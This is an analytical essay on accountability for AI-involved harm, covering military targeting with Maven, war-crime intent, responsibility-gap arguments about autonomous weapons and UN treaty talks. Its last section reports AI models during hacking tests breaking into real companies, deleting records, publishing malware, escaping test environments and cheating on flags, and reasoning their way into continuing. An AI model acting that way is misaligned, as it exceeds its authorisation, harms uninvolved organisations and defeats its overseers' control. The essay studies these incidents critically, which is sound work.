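A breach of the laws of war is a war crime only if the perpetrator had a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". The United States has not joined the court, but most of its allies have. Launching an indiscriminate attack, one not properly directed at a specific military objective, is also a war crime. The UN mission relied on this second crime. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the mission's report.

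| | State of mind needed | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security | Intent and knowledge. Even gross negligence is not enough. | Nobody involved seems to have known it was a school, so the strike falls "well short" of a war crime. |
| Asser Institute | Intent, knowledge or recklessness, which gross failures to verify can help to prove. | The failures were so obvious that it would be difficult to deny intent or a conscious acceptance of the risk. |
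| UN mission | Recklessness, meaning awareness of a substantial risk. | The United States knew of the risk and attacked anyway, which went beyond negligence. |

Part of this disagreement is about whether recklessness is legally enough for a conviction. If it is, an attacker who suspects that a building is a school and doesn't check is guilty, but that attacker may escape conviction if only intent and knowledge count. Lawfare also argues that sufficiently reckless attackers may have committed a war crime, while Boothby holds that an attack on civilians is a war crime only if it was intentional.

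Just Security was writing in the spring, when the only explanation was an old database entry that nobody had questioned. According to the UN mission's later account, the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently. If officers were acting on that intelligence, somebody had probably thought about this particular building shortly before the attack, which makes it less likely that the school was one unexamined entry among a thousand. The Pentagon has not confirmed this account, and it is unclear how it fits with the reports about the database.

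The mission's finding deserves some weight. Its members also concluded that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity, so it is hard to accuse them of favoring Iran. But their standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. They worked from interviews, satellite images, videos, munitions analysis and Iranian statements. YAC News's list of their evidence includes no American targeting records, which would be the best evidence of what anyone at CENTCOM knew.

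The mission also attributed awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. The government had the information that the building was a school, in the analyst's note of 2019, but the officer who approved the strike may never have seen it. Bo's inference from obvious carelessness to intent faces the same difficulty, because the more strongly the system's output indicated that the building was a base, the easier it is to believe that the officer was simply mistaken.

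AI can therefore make this element harder to prove, because a program has no intent and a person who relies on it may sincerely believe its output. AI can also make the element easier to prove. No warnings that Maven repeated old errors have come to light, but if commanders had received such warnings and told their staff to rely on it anyway, the warnings would be evidence of recklessness.

### Commanders and dereliction of duty

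Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish those crimes. Just Security says the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, and doubts that anyone at CENTCOM did. But the Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, and requires only that military commanders should have known in the circumstances.

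This lower standard makes less difference than one might expect, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the law requires intent, and every officer below the commander honestly believed that the building was a base, there is no crime for the commander to answer for, though there might be one on the UN mission's view of recklessness.

AI could widen this gap. A commander who ignores signs that a unit is shooting civilians is responsible for that unit's crimes. But software is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the doctrine may not cover a commander who ignores signs that a targeting program is unreliable, unless a human subordinate also committed a crime.

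Just Security argues that American military law offers a more realistic route. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. If a particular officer had to confirm that the target information was current and didn't, that could be enough for a court-martial.

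Using Maven does not remove this duty, and if the system logs each user's actions, the logs could help prosecutors show who accepted the old record. But Maven may also give the officer a defence. It would be harder to call the officer negligent for working as instructed if the officer's superiors had introduced Maven to replace manual checks, assigned a few people to work that hundreds used to do, and expected approvals within minutes.

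Article 92 also applies only to uniformed members of the armed forces, not to Palantir's engineers, civilian intelligence staff or the defence secretary. A court-martial might therefore convict the person who clicked on the building while the officials who cut the civilian-harm programme faced no charge. That officer might well deserve some punishment, as Vasquez did in Tempe, but would also be a moral crumple zone for the people who decided how the checking would work.

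## Weapons that choose their own targets

An officer had to approve each target that Maven proposed, so investigators of the Minab bombing can at least ask who approved the school. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone's approval. Simple ones have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, searches for signals from enemy radars, and dives into a radar when it finds one. The soldiers who launch it choose the area and the type of target, but they may not know which radar it will hit.

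Some philosophers think more capable weapons of this kind would create a responsibility gap, because nobody could fairly be blamed for some of the killings. Human Rights Watch has used a legal version of this argument to call for a ban, and governments have been discussing the weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

### How the gap argument runs

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the argument its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that the people who make and use a machine are normally responsible for what it does because they control it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict what it will do. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and he doubted that traditional ideas of responsibility could close the gap.

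Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they are surrendering. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Put together, the two philosophers' reasoning runs as follows:

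1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
3. The programmers could not foresee this attack, and may have warned the military that the aircraft sometimes chooses the wrong targets.
4. The commander ordered the mission but not this attack, and could not foresee it either.
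5. The aircraft cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
6. There is no other plausible candidate, so nobody is responsible for these deaths.
7. It is therefore wrong to use the aircraft.

Sparrow's opening premise matters as much as his search for someone to blame. He thinks we owe it even to our enemies to take their deaths seriously enough that someone accepts responsibility for them. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone to answer for their deaths treats them like vermin.

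### Why not the programmer?

Sparrow compares the programmers to the parents of an adult child, as List does with the designers of AI systems. The programmers shaped the aircraft, but it now makes choices they did not make for it.

This comparison works best for a machine that keeps learning during its missions. Many machine-learning systems stop learning before release, so their developer can test the same version the military will use. Testers still can't predict every choice, but they can estimate how often the system makes a bad one. A developer who skips those tests or hides the results is at fault for what follows, as XYZ Corp. was in the California example.

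Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if the developer tested the aircraft properly and disclosed its error rate. But the responsibility then moves to the people who read the test results and decided to use the aircraft anyway.

### Why not the commander?

Armies would prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow objects that a commander's orders influence but do not determine what an autonomous weapon does. The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it seems to blame the commander for its choices.

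Johannes Himmelreich replies in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that the argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether such weapons do harm. They decide whether to launch one, and can often decide where it flies and for how long. A commander can also foresee that a weapon will kill wrongfully without knowing whom it will kill, just as a drunk driver can foresee that he might hit a pedestrian without knowing which one. Suppose tests show that the aircraft wrongly attacks one in every 200 groups of people it encounters. A commander who sends it on missions with 400 such encounters should expect two wrongful attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 87 per cent.

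Marcus Schulzke argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide decisions among many people, and that senior officers share responsibility for what their soldiers do because they set the conditions in which the soldiers act. Those officers would still share responsibility if a machine replaced a soldier.

These replies work for careless commanders, but a careful commander is a harder case. A commander might use an aircraft that makes fewer mistakes than any human pilot and confine it to a desert where only enemy tanks operate, and it might still bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander took a small, justified risk and hardly deserves the blame that a murderous pilot would. This case does leave a gap in responsibility, because a human pilot who dropped the bomb would have been guilty of a crime.

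It does not follow that the commander should have sent the pilot. If a well-made missile suffers a rare fault and kills a family, there may be nobody to blame, yet few people conclude that using missiles is always wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, for instance between soldiers and civilians, and that some autonomous weapons would. If they are right, the premise that somebody must answer for every death is too strong. It is easier to accept the weaker premise that anyone who uses a weapon must take proper care over whom it might kill, and must answer for failing to do so.

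### Why not the machine?

Most of Sparrow's critics agree that the aircraft itself cannot be responsible. They object that Sparrow treats its choices as independent enough to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not independent enough to make the aircraft responsible. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), considers this combination incoherent. He argues that either the machine is a genuine agent and bears responsibility, or its "decisions" result from decisions that people made earlier. The second option is close to the tool view.

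Robillard may go too far, because there are real cases in between. Sparrow's example is the child soldier, who makes choices that the commander does not control but is too young to bear full responsibility for them. A dog that bites a visitor is similar. But these cases count against a responsibility gap, because people who use an agent that cannot answer for itself take on more responsibility. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15, and most people would blame an adult who armed a child and sent them into a village, whatever the adult expected to happen there.

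The list of candidates also leaves out the state, which must answer for its armed forces here as in Minab. It owes compensation for the attack on the surrendering soldiers whether or not anyone can prove that a general foresaw it. This closes the gap in liability between states, though it may do little for someone who wants to see a person put on trial.

### Four gaps, no gap, or a welcome one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that the debate has run several problems together. In the case of the surrendering soldiers, their four gaps would look like this:

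- A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame or punishment for the deaths.
- A moral accountability gap exists if nobody who built or used the aircraft can explain why it attacked.
- A public accountability gap exists if officials cannot give the public that explanation.
- An active responsibility gap exists if, before the attack, the engineers and officers did not recognise that preventing it was their job, or were not able or motivated to do it.

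The division is useful because each gap can exist without the others. The careful commander may deserve no punishment but still owe the soldiers' families an explanation. People who received Robodebt notices faced a public accountability gap even though any clerk could have explained the formula.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, such as a white flag being a reason not to shoot. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understood both what the system could do and their own responsibility for it. The tracing condition would require an army to identify and train that person before the mission, which deals with Sparrow's problem while somebody can still prevent the deaths.

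In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. Tigard points out that holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking them to justify themselves, or imposing a sanction, and that when one of these makes no sense, another usually does. People can demand reasons from a ministry, and engineers can correct or withdraw the aircraft. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody has anything to answer for, but it is less satisfying on punishment, because correcting an aircraft doesn't punish anyone.

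In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher concentrates on that remainder. He argues that people who suffer a serious wrong want to see someone punished, and that robots will increasingly cause harm for which no person deserves punishment. Compensation does not satisfy that desire. One danger is that the public will pick a scapegoat, and an operator in a moral crumple zone would be a convenient one for the deployer.

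Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) is about decisions in which every option seriously wrongs somebody, such as choosing which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Making such a choice and answering for it can be a heavy burden, and Danaher thinks it may sometimes be better to let a machine carry out the decision. This argument has some merit in a hospital, where the doctor did not cause the shortage and both patients have agreed to be treated. It is much less persuasive in war, because the people the weapon may kill have agreed to nothing, and the burden it lifts from officers is one of the things that might make them hesitate.

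### An excuse, or a reason not to deploy?

Sparrow argues that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can answer for its killings. If so, whoever chose to use the weapon did something wrong, and they can be blamed for that choice because they had full control over it. After a massacre by such a weapon, a defence minister could borrow from this literature to say that nobody is to blame because nobody could have predicted what the machine did, but only by leaving out this part of Sparrow's argument.

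Matthias's version is easier to misuse because it assumes that society cannot realistically refuse learning machines, which would imply that no one is at fault for using them. But an army can refuse a particular weapon, limit where it flies, or wait for better tests. In AB 316, California barred the defence that an AI "autonomously caused" the harm. That defence is roughly the gap argument without its conclusion.

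The argument gives a strong reason not to deploy a weapon that goes on learning in the field, or that nobody has tested in conditions like those of the mission, because its commander would have no basis for saying that the risk was justified. There is little reason on these grounds to hold back a drone that attacks only radars and has a known error rate. The argument therefore supports restrictions on unpredictable weapons better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons.

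### Human Rights Watch's case for a ban

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch turned the philosophers' argument into a legal one. It accepted that a commander who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians would be guilty of a crime, but it was concerned about attacks that nobody intended. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Even if the law treated the weapon as a subordinate, its commander might not understand it well enough to know what it was about to do.

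Human Rights Watch expected civil lawsuits to fail too. Governments are often immune from such suits, American law protects many military contractors, and a victim in a war zone would struggle to bring a product liability claim in a foreign court. A scheme that paid victims without proof of fault would help them financially, but it would not condemn anyone or deter future attacks. The organisation concluded that states should ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone used them.

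Most of these obstacles have little to do with autonomy. A government's immunity would also protect it if a human pilot had dropped the bomb. Officers approved the targets in the Minab bombing, and there was still no prompt public account of it. Autonomy does remove the person who makes the final choice, whom a court could sometimes convict. That loss is serious in a case like Sparrow's, where a pilot would have known that the soldiers were surrendering, but it matters less when everyone involved would have made the same honest mistake.

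### What governments agreed that machines cannot bear

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2019 governments adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another, agreed several years before the headlines about Grok's apology, is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

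The principle about accountability does not close the responsibility gap by itself. Sparrow would agree with the principle, since his argument for the gap rests partly on the claim that a machine cannot be responsible. Governments also have to settle which person or institution is responsible.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked on this between 2024 and 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December 2025, goes further than the 2019 principle. Under the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals always remain responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". States must ensure that individuals can be held accountable, keep the weapons within a human chain of command, and have effective ways to investigate incidents. They should also give operators training and interfaces they can understand.

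The words "for their decisions" make a commander answerable for launching the weapon, as Himmelreich would want, but not clearly for the target it then selects. A careful commander could have made a good decision to launch, and the draft would then leave the state as the main party answerable.

In March 2026 the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomed this part of the draft. But its statement to the experts, *Box V* (2026), adds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. This warning is sensible, because a treaty that declared an officer responsible for a weapon the officer could neither understand nor stop would only write a moral crumple zone into international law.

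One of the draft's practical measures, which directly addresses Matthias's worry, is that states should make sure a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Such a weapon would be easier to test, and its commander would have fewer grounds for claiming surprise.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, France said the report left out several subjects that needed more work, including limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters and how to put accountability into practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. The report still has measures on responsibility,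 but it lost wording on the kind of weapon for which the gap argument is strongest.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

The final report also contains the group's first agreed description of an autonomous weapon. The description covers a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A programme like Maven, in which officers approve targets, seems to fall outside this description unless it is connected to weapons that could attack without their approval.

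Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the description leaves a lot open. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", like a missile and its launcher, but the final one requires only that they operate together. In a military network, a sensor might spot a target, a program confirm it and another device attack it, and the combination might change from one attack to the next. Sari is mainly concerned about which equipment the laws of war would require states to review. The looser wording also makes it harder to say in advance which officer is in charge of "the weapon", a new form of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

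Many governments want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In resolution 80/57, the United Nations General Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for negotiations on such a treaty. Governments disagree about which weapons to ban. The December draft prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. Those laws already forbid attacks with such weapons, so the ban would mostly repeat existing law.

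In a working paper of August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026), which promotes the laws of war, proposes new rules for autonomous weapons. They would ban those that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ban would rule out the aircraft in Sparrow's example, because it targets soldiers, who can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. The restriction would keep autonomous weapons from targeting ordinary buildings, such as the school in Minab, which are military targets only while someone is using them for military purposes.

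A rule like this doesn't depend on settling the philosophical argument. If it is illegal to use an autonomous weapon against people, a commander who does so is at fault for that choice, whether or not anyone could have predicted what the weapon would do.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI, and that each state should decide how people control them. It added that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Turkey opposed a binding treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that the report's references to human control created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control.

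The United States also prefers voluntary norms. It praised the report's explanation of human judgement and control, and wanted the group to continue "elaborating and clarifying" how the existing rules apply. It said the review of modified weapons was one subject on which the experts had run out of time.

These governments are right that there is no legal vacuum, since the rules that applied in Minab also apply to autonomous weapons. But the American request for clarification also supports the other side. If experts from the leading military powers could not agree how the rules apply after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, a commander in the field can plausibly claim not to have known how they apply.

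More detailed rules would make it easier to assign responsibility because they create duties that a particular person can breach. After an attack, people can disagree widely about whether someone took "all feasible precautions". The December draft would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon may carry out on its own. An officer who let a weapon fly for six hours when the limit was two could not excuse the breach by saying that the weapon behaved unpredictably. States could adopt such limits voluntarily, as the United States prefers, and discipline their own officers for ignoring them. A treaty would let other states complain if a state failed to do so.

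### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Human Rights Watch had judged the September report incomplete but good enough to start from, and its *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) urged the members to begin negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaigners' count of supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

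The majority could not outvote the opponents. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. The treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument" that might not be binding. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

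Løvold blames both countries in the headline and describes both as weakening the text during the week. But the article's specific evidence about the last hours concerns Russia, and some of it comes from what delegates said in the corridors outside a closed meeting. The United States had opposed an immediate move to a treaty, but in September it had also asked for a multi-year mandate with more meetings.

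The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide only then whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable. The experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument, and they must now produce one, but any state can still refuse binding rules in 2028 as easily as it could in 2026. Løvold thinks that states that want a treaty will have to negotiate it elsewhere. They could do so without Russia and the United States, though the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.

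### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

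Even putting it in writing would not have settled much, because a person can be involved in a decision by choosing the area a drone will search, or by approving a long list of targets in a few minutes.

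## AI models that broke into real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Like Sparrow's hypothetical aircraft, which bombs soldiers that nobody told it to attack, the models attacked targets that nobody had chosen. These are the hardest cases for the tool view, because none of the companies wanted the break-ins, and Anthropic investigated and found fault with its models' conduct as well as its own test set-up.

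### The exercises

Developers give their models hacking exercises to find out how much damage the models could do. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes four incidents in exercises built by the same outside company. Claude's instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. They said that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left a connection open.

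| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
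| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity. The earliest was in January, but Anthropic did not find any of the incidents until it searched its records in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Two of the victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them.

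Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had no open connection but found their own way out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on the test. Meta's incident resembled Anthropic's and involved the same testing company, Irregular. In September, The Indian Express reported Google's incident under the headline "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI".

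### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and surroundings. On this account, Claude attacked real companies because it believed its instructions, which said that it was in a simulation. This is consistent with the tool view, because people had given the tool false information.

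Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew this judgement. The company had relied on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, and now thought it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Reporters made a similar mistake when they took Grok's note as evidence of what xAI was doing.

To test Mythos 5's apparent belief, researchers restarted the model partway through the recorded incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the original evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted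 the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and calls this "biased reasoning". It calls the willingness to risk harm to finish a task "recklessness".

In July Anthropic had taken some comfort from the fact that the internal research model stopped attacking by itself. But the model kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Opus 4.7 did better in the same kind of test, and was much less likely to go ahead with the attack when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it.

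Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour, but it found that a decision by its staff had probably made it worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because employees found it more usable, and it now considers leaving out the training a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the final Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8.

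Anthropic was investigating itself, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. But there is some reason to trust the September correction, because it is worse for Anthropic than the July account. A customer would rather hear that a contractor misconfigured a network than that the product is reckless. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to conduct its own investigation.

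### What the model's recklessness explains

Closing the open connection would not have solved the whole problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the Institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration cannot explain that incident.

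Anthropic's later experiments support the same conclusion. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. It also tested the limits of its environment in about 60 per cent of runs on ordinary programming and data tasks. A company that repaired only the network would leave the fault in the model uncorrected.

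Calling a model reckless in this sense therefore helps people predict and correct what it will do elsewhere. As Floridi and Sanders would point out, people can do this without settling whether the model has a mind or deserves blame.

This does not excuse Anthropic either. The company told its models to attack, ran them without the safeguards in its public products, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. It acknowledged in July that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran might have prevented the incidents. The company is also responsible for the model's recklessness, because its staff trained the model and chose which version to release.

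Johnson's point that running an unpredictable system is itself a risk applies well to these cases. The tool view is right about who should answer for the model's behaviour, but the actor view describes that behaviour better, because treating the model as a passive instrument would leave out much of what went wrong.

A deployer would have a better excuse if it had licensed the model from a developer that concealed such test results. When Anthropic tests its own model, it is both developer and deployer.

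### Hackers in the headlines

CNN's headline about Meta, which Willison (2026) quotes, was "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing". The Associated Press's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the model had gone online "on its own" and mentioned worries about "bots going rogue". These descriptions leave out the company's instructions. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) explained that testers had told the model to hack something, and it hacked a real company instead of a practice target.

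Meta's spokesperson said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", its contractor, had inadvertently given the model internet access. Irregular said this was the same fault that Anthropic had already disclosed, and it denied that there had been a "sandbox escape", according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). The contractor's error was real, but Meta's account left out that Meta had chosen the contractor, and an open connection doesn't explain why the model kept going once it reached a stranger's computer. Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta that such misconfigurations were "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

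In these cases, journalists attributed the break-ins to AI, while the companies at first preferred to talk about faulty equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company* (2026) used better wording than either, reporting that the company had revealed that "its systems hacked other firms". This names the company, makes clear that the systems belonged to it, and states what they did.

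The legal news site Above the Law argues that OpenAI turned its incident into a cautionary tale about AI killing everyone, and that this drew the media's attention away from whether anybody had broken the law.

### Whose intent?

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises that a person who knowingly used an unknown vulnerability to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. The companies' staff wanted their models to break into practice machines, but there is no public evidence that any of them wanted a model to enter a real company's systems.

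A company normally acquires criminal intent through its employees, and a model is not an employee, so a prosecutor probably could not combine the model's apparent intention with the company's decision to run the test. Charging staff as the model's accomplices would not work either because, as Just Security explains, accomplices must consciously take part in the wrongdoing. Similarly, the basic British offence of unauthorised access requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised.

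According to Ropes & Gray (2026), an American court held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that when an AI agent helps a user navigate a website, the user, not the AI, accesses it. If other courts applied this to the tests, they would treat the developers as having accessed the victims' systems, but a prosecutor would still have to prove that the developers meant to do so.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice would not settle a criminal case, because someone who enters a computer out of curiosity may still be guilty. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over any of the incidents by early December.

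Knowledge may be easier to prove if a company deliberately avoided finding out what its agents were doing. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the blogger seldo points to a research paper on the same test, co-written by OpenAI staff and published in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure. An earlier OpenAI model had captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it had captured the other 90 through weaknesses it was not supposed to use. This shows that OpenAI could expect its agents to ignore the intended route, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside another company's computers.

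Such evidence is more useful for proving negligence, which does not require knowledge. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of the loss from a break-in is the money spent investigating it. Strict liability may not help either, because American rules on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, mainly cover physical harm.

### Making the principal answer

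Several legal scholars have proposed to address the problem of intent by treating an AI system as an agent in some respects but holding its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, responsible for what it does.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that people could escape liability by using programs that have no intentions. They propose judging AI by objective standards. A court would either compare the AI's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, or presume the intention that such conduct normally implies. The people and companies behind the AI would be liable, and replacing a human with a program would not reduce the care they owe.

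Under this proposal, a court could ask whether a careful human security tester would have published the malicious software, without having to decide what Mythos 5 believed. Anthropic came close to answering that question in July, when it wrote that the model's efforts would probably have shown "a human participant" that this was no longer an exercise.

A human tester may still be the wrong comparison, because people usually know whether they are in a simulation, while a model that spent much of its training in simulations has some reason to expect another one. Presuming intention is also more acceptable when the result is compensation than when it is a conviction, because a conviction would label a company a criminal hacker for something nobody there decided to do.

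Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues go further in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights, and that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders. They worry that a perfectly obedient AI would make an ideal henchman. Nobody had ordered a crime in the test incidents, but the proposal would still matter because an agent with a duty not to hack strangers would need to check whether it had permission.

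The incidents also show how such a design could fail. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it was connected to was not real. A model can accept the right rule and still break it by misjudging the facts, so developers would also have to train it to treat a target as real whenever it is unsure.

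Another objection is that a duty means little if the AI that bears it cannot pay or be punished, and that the duty might give the AI's owner an excuse. A company could say that its AI broke the law and the company did not. O'Keefe and colleagues want the AI's duties to supplement human responsibility, and legislators would need to say so explicitly.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes making developers of advanced AI strictly liable for the harm it causes, on the grounds that building it is abnormally dangerous. Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so courts would also add punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become such disasters. The aim is to make companies account for the larger risk while they can still be sued.

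Suppose that one in every 100 failures of some kind causes $100 billion of damage, and the other 99 cause $1 million each. If the developer could pay only $10 billion, $90 billion would go uncompensated. Spreading that over the 99 smaller cases would add about $909 million to the award in each. If the disaster happened once in 10,000 failures instead, it would add only about $9 million. Nobody knows which rate is closer for AI models that escape from tests, so the award would depend almost entirely on which expert the court believed.

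The more serious difficulty is that a company that expects a $909 million bill has a strong reason not to search the records of its safety tests. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and might never have faced a claim if it had not looked. Weil's rule would work better if companies also had a duty to keep and review test records, and if those that reported incidents promptly paid lower damages.

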